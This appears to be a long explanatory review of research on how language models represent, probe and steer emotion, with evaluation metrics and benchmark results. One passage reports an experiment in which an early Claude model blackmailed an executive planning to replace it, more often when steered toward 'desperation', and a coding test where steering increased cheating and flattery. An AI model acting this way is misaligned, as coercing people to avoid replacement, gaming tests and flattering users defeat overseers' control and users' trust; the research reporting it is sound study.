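GPT-2 produced no meaningful tree. The Llama models did, and their trees had more emotion words and more levels as model size increased from 8 to 70 to 405 billion parameters. The researchers measured this growth by adding up the depths of all the words in each tree, and the trend held at different thresholds. Words from the same group in Shaver's hierarchy tended to share a parent.

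Okawa and colleagues then repeated the test with GoEmotions posts instead of GPT-4o's sentences, with versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 instead of the original Llama models, and with "sentiment" instead of "emotion" in the added phrase. Similar emotions still grouped together each time, so the result probably doesn't depend on one prompt or on GPT-4o's style. However, readers have to judge the groupings in these checks mostly by eye, from coloured diagrams.

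The evidence that larger models also become more human-like is weaker. The researchers compared the clusters in each tree with distances on Shaver's wheel and found correlations of 0.38 for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.64 for the 70-billion model and 0.51 for the largest. A second measure, which counted the steps between words in the tree, gave 0.55, 0.60 and 0.55. The 70-billion model scored highest on both. The researchers also ran ordinary hierarchical clustering on the models' internal representations, and those groupings did not match the psychologists' categories. They see this as an advantage of their own method, but it also means that the resemblance to human categories depends on how one extracts the tree. If a method is chosen because it gives the best match, that match is poor evidence of a resemblance.

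In the scenario test described earlier, Llama 405B identified the exact emotion word 15.2% of the time and the correct group, out of six, 87.1% of the time. The researchers also told the model to answer as 26 different personas, and accuracy was higher for personas with larger trees (a correlation of 0.84). A larger tree might help the model recognise emotions. Alternatively, some personas might just make the model repeat one word, such as "frustration", which would both shrink the tree and lower accuracy.

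Surprise was the hardest of the six groups for Llama 405B, which recognised it 41.7% of the time, compared with 56.4% for human participants. A web summary by the researchers' group, Physics of AI, gives 70% for the same model, so the figure is not very stable. Okawa and colleagues suspected that reinforcement learning might help, since surprise comes from a failed prediction and reinforcement learning adjusts a model when its predictions fail. They compared a smaller model, Mistral-7B, with a version trained on social tasks such as negotiation and persuasion. Recognition of surprise rose from 20.0% to 33.3%, while recognition of the other emotions hardly changed.

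This result is small. Only three of the 135 words belong to surprise, and with 20 scenarios per word, correct answers rose from 12 to 20 out of 60. The reported test statistic (χ² = 6.40, p = 0.011) is consistent with nine correct answers gained and one lost. The explanation is also doubtful, because ordinary pretraining adjusts a model after prediction errors too. Perhaps the negotiations contained many unexpected offers. Training a model on the same conversations without reinforcement learning would help to separate the two explanations.

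### Understanding or vocabulary?

A model could produce a sensible emotion tree just by learning which emotion words go together. Okawa and colleagues provide some evidence for this by applying the same algorithm to wine aromas. They took 126 aroma words from a standard wine-tasting wheel, had GPT-4o write ten sentences for each, and recovered well-organised groups from Llama 405B's probabilities. This shows, as they say, that the method generalises. But Llama has never smelled wine, so the method can evidently recover a hierarchy that a model has learned only from text, and a good emotion tree doesn't require more than that either.

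Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found a lot of emotional structure in the static embeddings of Google's Gemma 2 27B. Static embeddings are the fixed lists of numbers that a model stores for each token, before it takes any context into account. Their ordering of emotions by pleasantness correlated at 0.48 with human ratings, and the correlation rose to 0.72 two-thirds of the way through the model. For arousal, it rose from 0.18 to 0.67, although that result was less stable. Context strengthens the match with human ratings, but recognisable families of emotions appear without it.

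Models also do better when the wording makes the emotion explicit. Inoshita and colleagues scored each GoEmotions category on how closely its posts resembled the name of the emotion and how often they contained words associated with it. Models and annotators agreed more on categories with higher scores (a correlation of 0.51). The models' answers correlated with the annotators' at 0.59 to 0.76 for gratitude, which people usually express by saying thanks, but at only 0.05 to 0.18 for realization. The eviction message contains no emotion word, so a good score on posts full of explicit cues is weak evidence of how a system would handle it.

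However, the algorithm compares only the model's responses to sentences, never the emotion words directly. The 87.1% accuracy came from scenarios that GPT-4o had to write without the target word, and a model couldn't reach that accuracy without somehow connecting situations to emotions. But synonyms were allowed, so a scenario for "despair" could contain "hopeless". A better test would change the facts while keeping almost all the words. For example, the notice in "An eviction notice arrived this morning" could be for the writer or for the previous tenant, and a model that understands the situation should give a different answer in each case.

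Another weakness is that the sentences are synthetic, so GPT-4o determined which situations they describe. The researchers point out that if GPT-4o represents surprise poorly, it may have written too few surprising situations. That could change the tree, because the mix of sentences affects which word becomes the parent. The GoEmotions check partly addresses this by using real Reddit comments, but these aren't messages to an assistant, and the researchers show results for only the two smaller Llama models.

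The algorithm also assumes that the probability of an emotion word equals the model's estimate that the emotion applies. A sentence can be fully joyful and fully optimistic, but the probabilities of the two words can't add up to more than one. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, had Llama 3 models list all the emotions in a tweet and recorded the probabilities at each step. Larger and fine-tuned models often gave nearly all the probability to one label. In 48% to 69% of the cases where a model named a second emotion, it was not the one previously ranked second. A low probability therefore doesn't mean that the model would classify the emotion as absent. If a model gave all the probability to one word each time, every cell linking two different words would be zero and there would be no tree, however well the model could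 recognise emotions. But this tendency should shrink the trees of larger models, so it can't explain why Llama's trees grew with model size.

The tree leaves out valence and arousal, as Okawa and colleagues acknowledge. It can place "despair" under "sadness" without recording how unpleasant or intense either feeling is. Links are also ambiguous, since "fear" and "anger" might be linked because the words have similar meanings or because situations such as an eviction tend to cause both. An assistant that fell back from a specific label to its parent would be safe if the link reflected similar meanings, but could easily be wrong if it reflected a shared cause.

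No independent rerun of the tree experiment seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest is Hollowell's study, which repeats Anthropic's work on emotion vectors instead. The models in the original experiment are now old, and the method is hard to apply to the newest closed models because it needs probabilities for all 135 words. Decision models don't quite solve this, because Jev and OpenAI Decisions round their probabilities to two decimals, according to Piccolo and colleagues. With 135 options, the average probability would be about 0.007, so most of the small values that the algorithm depends on would become 0.00 or 0.01. Recent open-weight models don't have this problem, so anyone with enough computing power could run the experiment on them.

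## Reading emotion from a model's internal activity

A language model computes its word probabilities from its activations, so a developer who can see the activations can look for emotion there without asking the model to name it. The developer needs an open-weight model or their own model, because companies that host models generally don't give customers the activations. The usual tools are probes and emotion vectors.

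### How to make a probe or an emotion vector

A probe is a simple classifier whose input is a model's activations. In the most common kind, each emotion has a list of weights, one per activation. For each emotion, the probe multiplies the activations by their weights and adds up the products. It then chooses the emotion with the highest total. To train the probe, a developer runs labelled messages through the language model, saves the activations from one layer and adjusts the probe's weights, leaving the language model unchanged, until the probe usually chooses the right label.

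An emotion vector comes from averaging instead. Sofroniew and colleagues made theirs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four steps:

1. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every word, or 205,200 stories in all. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations and thoughts.
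2. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations for each emotion. They skipped the first 49 tokens of each story, where the emotion might not be apparent yet.
3. From each emotion's average they subtracted the average across all the emotions.
4. They ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model and found the main directions in which those activations varied, enough to explain half of the variance. They then removed these directions from every vector, because variation in neutral text is unlikely to be about emotion.

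If *m*ₑ is the average for emotion *e*, *m* is the average across emotions and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the neutral directions, the emotion vector is

*v*ₑ = *d*ₑ − Σₖ (*d*ₑ · *p*ₖ) *p*ₖ, where *d*ₑ = *m*ₑ − *m*.

Suppose a model had only two activations per token. If the "desperate" stories average (5, 3) and all the stories average (4, 1), the difference is (1, 2). If neutral dialogues vary only in the first number, removing that direction leaves the vector (0, 2). The reading for a new token is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching entry of the vector. A token with activations (9, 2) has a reading of 4, and one with (3, 5) has a reading of 10. Real models have thousands of activations per token in each layer. The researchers took most of their readings about two-thirds of the way through the model.

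Researchers can also use the same vector to change what a model does, which is called steering. They add a multiple of the vector to the model's activations as it runs, or subtract it, and see how the output changes.

### What the vectors respond to

The two main dimensions along which the 171 vectors vary roughly reproduce Russell's circle of valence and arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues identified them using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next most important direction at right angles to it, and so on. The first component accounted for 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that also appear in an older study of human ratings, it correlated with valence at 0.81. The second component accounted for 15% of the variance and correlated with arousal at 0.66.

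The researchers regard this as a sanity check rather than a surprise, since even simple word embeddings might have a similar structure. Other models have given similar results. When Hollowell repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a model without post-training, the first two components accounted for 26.7% and 13.4%. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found correlations with valence of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller open models.

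Readings of arousal are less dependable. Van der Ben's team had each of their two models write a set of stories. With one set, the correlation with arousal never exceeded 0.21 in either model, while with the other it reached 0.41 and 0.45. In Hollowell's replication, the correlation was 0.67 with all 171 emotions, but the median fell to 0.43 with random sets of 27. All these correlations are between emotion vectors and ratings of emotion words, so they don't measure how often a reading of a message is right.

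Better evidence comes from changing the facts of a message while keeping almost all of its words. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages in which a user has taken Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, and varied only the dose. In one, the user feels great, reports that the pain has gone and asks for help getting more. A dose of 1,000 mg is harmless here, but 8,000 mg may be a life-threatening overdose. The model's early layers showed no clear difference between the two. In later layers, the "terrified" reading was higher for the larger dose, especially just before the reply. Counting emotion words could not produce this result, because those words were identical in both messages. However, the experiment covers only a few templates, and a model's training data could have described the danger of a paracetamol overdose many times.

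Researchers also disagree about whether the vectors track emotions or the situations that cause them. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method cannot separate the two. For example, the "desperate" vector makes the word "bankrupt" more likely. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a clear example of this kind of error in a Llama model. A probe had picked out one internal feature for excitement and another for confusion, but the first promoted words such as "festival", "concert" and "camping", and the second promoted "street" and "sidewalk".

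The Claude stories pair every topic with every emotion, which gives some protection against confusing the two. One of the 100 topics is a tenant receiving an eviction notice, for example, so the vector for "desperate" can't just be detecting evictions. But the model chose the details of the stories, and it turned a topic about finding a grandmother's ring in a pawn shop into a story about a bounced rent cheque and a man pawning his games console. Money trouble may well be part of the "desperate" vector. This isn't entirely a fault if the assistant has to respond to money trouble.

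A reading at a single token can be badly misleading. Hollowell ran about 25 million tokens of ordinary text through Gemma and found where each emotion vector's reading peaked. For 90 of the 171 emotions, the peak fell on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word. A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". Sixteen vectors for kinds of fear peaked on largely the same passages, and Hollowell says they behave like a single detector of racing hearts. The text around the peaks was usually emotional, so averaging readings over a message is probably safer than triggering an alarm on one token.

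### Whose emotion the reading describes

In the overdose message, the user feels great, but the "terrified" reading rises. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the reading as the model's assessment of the situation because it differs from the emotion the user expresses. A system that used this reading to label the user as terrified would be wrong, even though alarm is a sensible basis for the reply.

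To separate the user's emotion from the assistant's, the researchers wrote eight messages in which the two should differ. In one, the user has had chest pains for weeks and is sure they're nothing to worry about. In another, the user calls the assistant's last answer useless. Readings at the punctuation mark that ends the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with readings at the colon just before the assistant's reply. The "loving" reading rose at the colon in all eight cases. Readings during the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with those at the colon and 0.59 with those at the end of the user's message.

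The position of a reading therefore matters as much as the choice of vector. In an earlier result from the same paper, the expected vectors generally responded to the twelve messages that suggest an emotion without naming it, including "desperate" for the eviction notice. But the researchers took those readings at the colon, where the model is preparing its reply, so the readings may not reflect only what the model infers about the user.

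The model also represents the same emotion in more than one way. The researchers generated dialogues in which the human and the assistant had different, randomly chosen emotions, then made separate vectors for each party's emotion during its own turns and during the other party's turns. The vector for the human's anger while the human is speaking closely resembled the one for the assistant's anger while the assistant is speaking. The two vectors for the anger of the party not speaking also resembled each other. But the "present speaker" and "other speaker" vectors were nearly orthogonal (at right angles), so you can infer almost nothing about one from a high reading on the other.

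The results were much the same when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". They found no representation reserved for the user or for the assistant. The model seems to use the same pair of representations for any two speakers and to switch them with each turn. Vectors made from stories resemble the "present speaker" vectors, so a developer who applies them to the assistant's half of a conversation will mostly measure the tone of the assistant's own text. The "other speaker" vectors seem to mix the user's emotion with how the current speaker might react to it.

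Mentions of other people also make a user's emotions harder to read. When a sentence described two people with different emotions and then mentioned one of them again, the model's later layers represented that person's emotion again. If a user writes about a frightened sister, some of the fear in the readings is the sister's, and averaging the readings over the whole message would mix her fear with whatever the user feels.

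### The search for a lasting emotional state

A person who gets terrible news usually stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but measurements from the emotion vectors change with the text. So Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a signal that would show a speaker's underlying emotion at every token.

One study used generated dialogues in which an introduction gives a character an emotion. The character then expresses it, hides it or talks about something else. A probe trained on these dialogues chose among 15 emotions, so random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On dialogues it hadn't seen, the probe was right 71% of the time when the character expressed the emotion naturally and 76% when the character hid it. Its lowest accuracy was 39%, when the character discussed a neutral topic.

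These scores were high, but the researchers also ran the probe on ordinary documents. The passages with the highest readings contained little discernible emotion, and the readings were very low overall. They concluded that the probe may have learned quirks of the generated dialogues. The held-out test dialogues came from the same generator and would have had the same quirks, so testing on them could not expose the problem. A team that builds a probe from synthetic conversations should expect the same problem and test the probe on real ones.

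This failure doesn't rule out a lasting record, since the model may store the information in a form that a simple probe cannot read. The model may also not need such a record, because it can use attention to retrieve the information from earlier tokens.

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* seems at first to conflict with this. Zhang and Zhong (2025) had two models reply to emotional messages and trained a probe to identify the user's original emotion from activations partway through the reply. The probe could still identify it hundreds of tokens in. Anger and fear remained detectable longest, while joy and surprise faded faster.

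The two findings are compatible if the reply itself reveals the user's emotion. An assistant answering an angry message spends several sentences apologising and explaining, and a probe could detect the anger from those sentences. Zhang and Zhong offer a similar explanation for why anger and fear last. A classifier given only the text of the reply would be a useful comparison. If it did as well as the probe, there would be no reason to think the model was representing the user's emotion separately from its reply.

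### Decodable, understood and used

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) centre *From Encoding to Generation* on such a comparison. They trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, using descriptions of situations from Rashkin and colleagues' empathy dataset. They took 400 descriptions for each of ten emotions and kept a fifth for testing.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
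| Probe on the static embeddings, before the first layer | 54.5% |
| Classifier using weighted word counts, without a language model | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 of 28 | 63.6% |

The probe's 63.6% is far better than guessing, but a program that only counts words gets 54.6%, which isn't surprising when descriptions contain phrases such as "I was scared" and "I'm so thankful". The model's processing added about nine points, and with 800 test descriptions, that gain is probably real. There was no gain for some pairs of emotions. The probe told "afraid" from "terrified" 60.3% of the time, against 61.4% for word counts and 50% for guessing. It told "sad" from "devastated" 75.5% of the time, against 66.7% for word counts.

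The baseline shows why a probe can decode an emotion without the model having understood it. A probe succeeds if anything in the activations correlates with the label, and the activations always carry information about the message's words. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) compares this to a depression questionnaire that detects only people who say "I am depressed". Such a questionnaire could score well on a poorly chosen sample and still be useless in a clinic.

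One way to test whether probes detect only keywords is to remove the emotion words. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) provides test texts without them, and probes in six models separated the emotional texts from neutral ones perfectly. This is evidence that the probes detect more than keywords, but telling whether a text is emotional is easier than telling which emotion it expresses. The probes also reached a perfect score in early layers, so the two sets of texts may differ in some other simple way. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) instead probed for appraisals, the judgements about a situation that lead to an emotion in Scherer's theory, and reports a psychologically plausible structure. For an assistant, an estimate of how much control the user seems to have over the situation might be more useful than another emotion label.

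A model may represent information correctly without that information affecting its output. Steering can test whether it does by changing the model's activations, whereas a probe only reads them. Sofroniew and colleagues used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the typical size of the activations, raised this to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector at the same strength reduced it to zero. Steering also changed how often the model flattered users. In a coding test, adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often without visible emotion in its writing.

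So these directions affect behaviour, at least when researchers manipulate them. That does not establish that the model's representation of a user's despair shapes an ordinary reply. Researchers could test this by removing the "desperate" direction from the activations at the user's tokens alone and checking whether the reply gets worse.

In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) steered how a model classifies the emotion in a text. They trained a small network to shift the model's activations towards a chosen emotion while keeping the rest of the meaning. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of English texts that the model labelled with the chosen emotion rose from 9% to 83% on average. But they trained the network specifically to make the model produce those emotion words, so the result shows only that the label can be controlled. The model may normally choose its labels in a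 different way.

### From the user's emotion to the reply

Bollepally and colleagues also tested whether the user's emotion carried over into the model's replies. They generated 20 replies per emotion and measured how closely the activations for each message and each reply aligned with the vector for the user's emotion. Average alignment was 0.239 for the messages and 0.125 for the replies, where 1 is perfect alignment and 0 is none. Alignment fell most for "furious" (by 0.269) and "angry" (by 0.229), and rose slightly for "grateful".

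A drop may be appropriate, since few angry people want an angry reply. The researchers' other explanation is that training has given the model a general preference for positive or neutral language, which may have been strengthened by their instruction to act as a medical assistant. That instruction is probably not the whole explanation, because Zhang and Zhong saw a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B without it. Another model judged 81% of Qwen3-4B's replies to joyful messages to be joyful, but only 18% of its replies to angry messages to be angry. Neither study asked people whether the replies were good, so we can't tell whether they were tactful or evasive.

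The messages were also weak evidence of the labelled emotions, because each label describes a whole situation and the model saw only the first thing the person said. For example, the message "I spent 5 hours baking a cake yesterday" is labelled "furious". Before any reply, the labelled emotion had the best alignment for only half of the messages.

The same study found that, while writing its reply, the model paid 1.89 times as much attention to each emotion-related token in the user's message as to each of the other tokens. Attention is the weight a model gives to earlier tokens when it computes the next one. This result is easy to overinterpret, because the researchers chose the emotion-related tokens by their similarity to the emotion vector, and a high attention weight doesn't prove that a token influenced the reply.

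### Depth, language and model size

The two probing studies from 2025 reached rather different conclusions about where emotion is found and how easily a probe can read it.

| | Zhang and Zhong | Reichman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3 and Llama 3, up to 8 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 and Ministral |
| Test texts | English Reddit comments, many rewritten or invented by a model | Eight datasets by human writers, including tweets, headlines and plays |
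| Source of labels | A language model | The existing datasets |
| Average probe accuracy | 72% to 81% | 39% to 47% |
| Best depth | Halfway to three-quarters through | No clear trend |
| Persistence into the reply | Hundreds of tokens | Not tested |

The difference in accuracy mostly comes from how the methods were tested. Zhang and Zhong trained and tested their probes on a single collection labelled by Qwen3-32B, so a high score means the probes agree with another language model. Reichman and colleagues found their emotional directions in synthetic sentences, then tested them on many kinds of human writing. A team that applies someone else's probe to its own users' messages is also using it on text unlike the text it was trained on, and should expect accuracy in the lower range.

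Studies of how emotional information varies with depth have measured different things. Zhang and Zhong trained a separate probe at each of five depths, and accuracy peaked halfway through a Llama model and three-quarters of the way through a Qwen one. Reichman and colleagues counted individual neurons that could tell one emotion from the rest, and found about as many in the first layer as in the last. Emotional information can be present in every layer and still be easiest to read in the middle. The best layer also varies between models, so a developer has to try several. Bollepally's probe did best at layer 11 of 28. van der Ben and colleagues found that the match with human valence ratings peaked before the middle of one model and then collapsed, while in the other it was near zero until the middle and then rose sharply.

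Before the first layer, Zhang and Zhong's probes did no better than guessing, whereas Bollepally's got 54.5%. This is probably because Zhang and Zhong read only the final token, which contains nothing about the earlier words until the model has processed them, while Bollepally's team averaged over the whole text. Much of the emotional signal is in the vocabulary from the beginning, but reading only the final token makes it look as if the network creates all of it.

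Only Reichman and colleagues tested languages other than English. They count five languages, although their datasets include texts in six (English, Spanish, German, Hindi, Italian and French). Probe accuracy was 40% to 45% in the other languages, about the same as in English, and each emotion corresponded to a similar direction across datasets. The structure was more distorted for Hindi and for German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The researchers limit their claim to languages and styles that are well represented in a model's training data. The finding is encouraging for a team launching in Italian, but less so for one launching in a language that is rare in its model's training data.

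In Zhang and Zhong's tests on Qwen3 models, a probe had less advantage over asking the model directly when the model was larger. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the probe was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for a direct question. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe was right 80.6% of the time and the direct question 78.7%. The probe had also learned the labelling conventions from training examples, which the question didn't provide. Today's general assistants run on far larger models, so asking them directly is likely to work about as well as using a probe.

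### Does this mean the model has emotions?

A model could represent emotions perfectly, including the user's, without having any of its own. People confuse the two because Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that resembles that of a person influenced by an emotion and that depends on the model's internal representations of emotion. The term applies whether or not the model feels anything.

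The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think even the functional claim goes too far, though not because models lack a body or consciousness. In their view, emotions both interpret a situation in a way that depends on the person and context, and reorganise how the mind works. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to flee, and these changes last for the whole episode.

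They accept that the model responds flexibly to context. But brain studies have found that the same emotion produces different patterns of activity in different people and on different occasions, so a consistent vector for fear looks to them more like the meaning of the word "fear" than like being afraid. This argument is less decisive than it seems, because the researchers averaged 1,200 stories to make each vector. Averaging produces a single vector however much the individual cases vary, so the vector's existence is poor evidence either for or against a consistent state.

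Their second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a language model goes through the same fixed sequence of computations for each token, whether the conversation is about a recipe or an overdose. Goldenberg and Gross see no narrowing of attention, no faster decisions and no lasting change in motivation, only a different probability for the next word. They would be persuaded by evidence of sustained changes in attention, processing speed and the type and likelihood of responses. The blackmail result arguably meets the last condition, since one vector more than tripled the rate of an extreme action. It doesn't meet the others, and the failure to find a lasting state gives their objection some support.

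Even if the vectors represent only concepts of emotions, as Goldenberg and Gross suggest, a product team can use a reading in the same way. The vectors may still represent what a user expresses, and a classifier of users' emotions needs only concepts.

### What a team decides

The implicit representation of emotion is part of the language model, so leaving "respond to emotions" out of the instructions won't remove it. A team therefore can't honestly promise that its assistant never processes emotional information.

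Extraction, by contrast, requires a developer to choose the emotions, layer, tokens and threshold, write code to save the result, and repeat much of this work when the model changes. It adds little computation, since the model computes the activations anyway, and a reading can be ready before the reply begins. But a reading is harder to explain than a written label. Outside research, or experimental dashboards that show people what a model infers about them, the example assistant's team would need a specific reason to use a probe instead of a question in plain words.

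A saved reading is an explicit label, even if the log records it as "vector 37: 0.82" with no emotion word. If the log also contains an account number, the company has started a stored profile of that user. The team could limit this by running its probe only on test conversations from people who have agreed to take part, which would be enough to check whether the readings are accurate.

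## Testing whether the reading is correct

A team can measure how often an assistant's emotion readings are right by comparing them with labels from outside annotators, the user's own report or the user's later behaviour. The same system can get very different scores depending on which of these the team uses.

### Choosing the ground truth

Most emotion datasets, including GoEmotions, use labels from annotators who read a text and decide what emotion it expresses. Annotators are easy to hire, and they often agree well enough to produce a usable dataset. But they see the same words as the model, so both can be misled in the same way, and the model then gets a high score for matching the annotators' mistakes.

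In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025), 179 people chatted in writing with a customer-service bot that was secretly a human operator. Each participant labelled their own emotions in one conversation, and three outsiders labelled the same messages. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no more than chance), was 0.61 among the outsiders but only 0.21 between the outsiders and the participants. The participants were acting out assigned problems, which may have lowered their agreement with the outsiders.

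The outsiders agreed almost perfectly about gratitude (0.96), probably because they looked for phrases such as "thank you". But participants reported gratitude in only about a third of the messages that outsiders labelled as grateful. A model that detects such phrases would score very well against the outsiders' labels and still be wrong about most of the customers it called grateful. The outsiders also missed more than 70% of the instances of fear, relief and admiration, which appeared only in the participants' own reports.

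Disagreement with a label isn't always an error, though. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) questions the usual assumption that each utterance in a dialogue has one correct emotion. For the study, additional people relabelled parts of existing benchmarks to separate likely mistakes from utterances that fit several emotions.

The user's own report is the best available evidence of felt emotion. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) treats self-reports as objective ground truth, which is too strong because people forget, simplify and sometimes don't know what they feel. Timing also seems to matter. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, compared two collections of recorded speech. When speakers rated how pleasant their emotions were straight after talking, the match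 with outsiders' ratings was 0.30 to 0.35, on a scale where 1 means identical ratings. When speakers rated themselves after watching the recording, the match was 0.78. The second group were actors, which may explain part of the difference, but watching a recording of themselves also puts speakers partly in an outsider's position.

A user's later behaviour, such as asking for a human agent, needs no labelling, but it is often ambiguous. A user who closes the window may be furious or may have got what they came for. Behaviour is therefore a poor ground truth for what the user felt, though it is a good one when the team wants to predict the behaviour itself.

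### Agreement, kappa, precision and recall

Suppose a team collects 100 messages. The people who wrote them label 30 as sad, the model labels 40 as sad, and 20 messages are in both groups.

| | Author: sad | Author: not sad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: sad | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Model: not sad | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The model and the authors agree on 20 + 50 = 70 messages, or 70%. A model that never answered "sad" would also agree with the authors on 70 messages.

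Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. If the model gave its 40 "sad" labels at random, both would say "sad" for 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of messages and "not sad" for 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%, which makes 54% in total. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

κ = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35

The model that never says "sad" has a kappa of 0.

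Precision is 20/40 = 50%, so half of the messages the model labels sad are not sad. Recall is 20/30 = 67%, so it misses a third of the sad ones. F1 is 0.57. Whether this is good enough depends on how the label is used. The 20 false alarms do almost no harm if the label only makes the reply a little gentler, but they are embarrassing if it makes the assistant offer condolences.

Precision also depends on how common sadness is. Among 1,000 ordinary messages, perhaps only 30 are sad. With the same recall, the model would find 20 of them. But it would wrongly flag about 280 of the other 970 if its false alarm rate stayed at the 29% seen in the test. Precision would fall from 50% to about 7%. A test set full of emotional messages can therefore make a system look much better than it will be in use, and rare emergencies need a separate test for the same reason.

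### How well outsiders and models match authors

Li and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of how social media users, annotators and models label the emotions in the users' posts. They recruited 123 American social media users, who submitted 729 of their own posts from the past year and marked every emotion that each post expressed, using the 28 GoEmotions categories. Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the user's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts.

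Kappa with the authors' labels ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The table gives averages across emotions, and its last column shows the result after the researchers merged the categories into seven.

| Labeller | Precision | Recall | F1, 28 categories | F1, seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Annotators similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
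| Other annotators | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

The models' lead comes entirely from recall. They found more of the authors' emotions than people did, but their labels were no more likely to be right than those of similar annotators. The models' majority vote also labelled only 0.1% of posts neutral, compared with just over 4% for human annotators and 6.3% for authors. An assistant with this tendency would read emotions into neutral messages, such as requests for recipes.

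Merging the categories improved everyone's results, but an F1 of 0.54 still leaves many errors that go beyond confusing joy with excitement. Posts with explicit words such as "happy" were rarely misread. However, one writer introduced a pet with "He's a ringneck dove" and marked love, excitement and optimism, which nobody could reliably infer from that sentence.

The study has several limits. The models date from 2024. Only 44% of the posts were text without images, and none were messages to a chatbot. Authors labelled what their posts *expressed*, so the results don't show how well anyone read what the authors felt, which is probably harder. The researchers saw no reasonable basis in the post for 9.2% of these labels. They kept them because only the author can know, but some may be careless clicks.

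### Newer models and real conversations

Language models do better than people on standard tests of emotional intelligence. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports an average of 81% for six models and 56% for humans. But test questions have set answers and contain the information needed to find them, while real users often leave that information out.

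*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), the test closest to an assistant's situation, uses 200 real conversations between people and chatbots. Participants could tag any turn with one or more of 20 emotion words, and eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to predict the tags. F1 for exact matches was only 0.106 to 0.141, and scores with partial credit for similar emotions were 0.227 to 0.278.

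These scores probably make the models look worse than they are. Some of the 20 words are nearly synonyms, such as "jittery" and "nervous", and because tagging was optional, a missing tag doesn't prove that the emotion was absent. Still, ten of the eleven models had almost the same exact-match score, so switching to another model would hardly have helped. With partial credit, models did worst on the users an affect-aware assistant most needs to read correctly, those whose mood had worsened by the end of the conversation (0.195, compared with 0.287 for those whose mood had improved).

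Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested a simpler judgement, whether a user was dissatisfied with ChatGPT's last reply. Of 824 messages from 107 real dialogues, 17.8% followed a reply that the user had marked as dissatisfying. The score is roughly a detector's average precision (the share of flagged messages that were flagged correctly) as it becomes less strict, and random guessing scores 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored 25.9%, while a small classifier trained on the same kind of dialogue scored 33.1%. Comparing each message with the user's previous one raised one method's score from 20.0% to 32.8%. This helped with short messages such as "SHORTER", which is hard to interpret alone but stands out after a longer request. However, a change of topic could also be mistaken for dissatisfaction.

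Models do much better when people write about their feelings. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to estimate how American service workers had rated their own feelings. The estimates correlated with the ratings at 0.67 for valence and 0.55 for arousal. But every text answered the question "How are you feeling?", and almost half were just lists of feeling words. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 accounts of real events, with emotion labels from the people who had experienced them. The stronger models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched or beat human observers on some tasks, but all the models had trouble with positive emotions. At least 227 of the accounts involved both positive and negative emotions, so a system that returns one label would have missed something in each.

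How much a subject matters to the speaker may explain some of these differences. In the study by El-Tawil and colleagues, models' estimates of valence barely matched self-reports when the content had little personal significance. For the most significant content, the match reached 0.8 in one collection and 0.7 in the other. The best-performing model had also rated the significance, so its ratings may partly reflect which passages were easy for it to assess. Models still could barely predict self-reported arousal in the unacted recordings, even from audio.

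Later models may improve on all these scores, but they can't recover a feeling that left no trace in the conversation.

### Does it work equally well for everyone?

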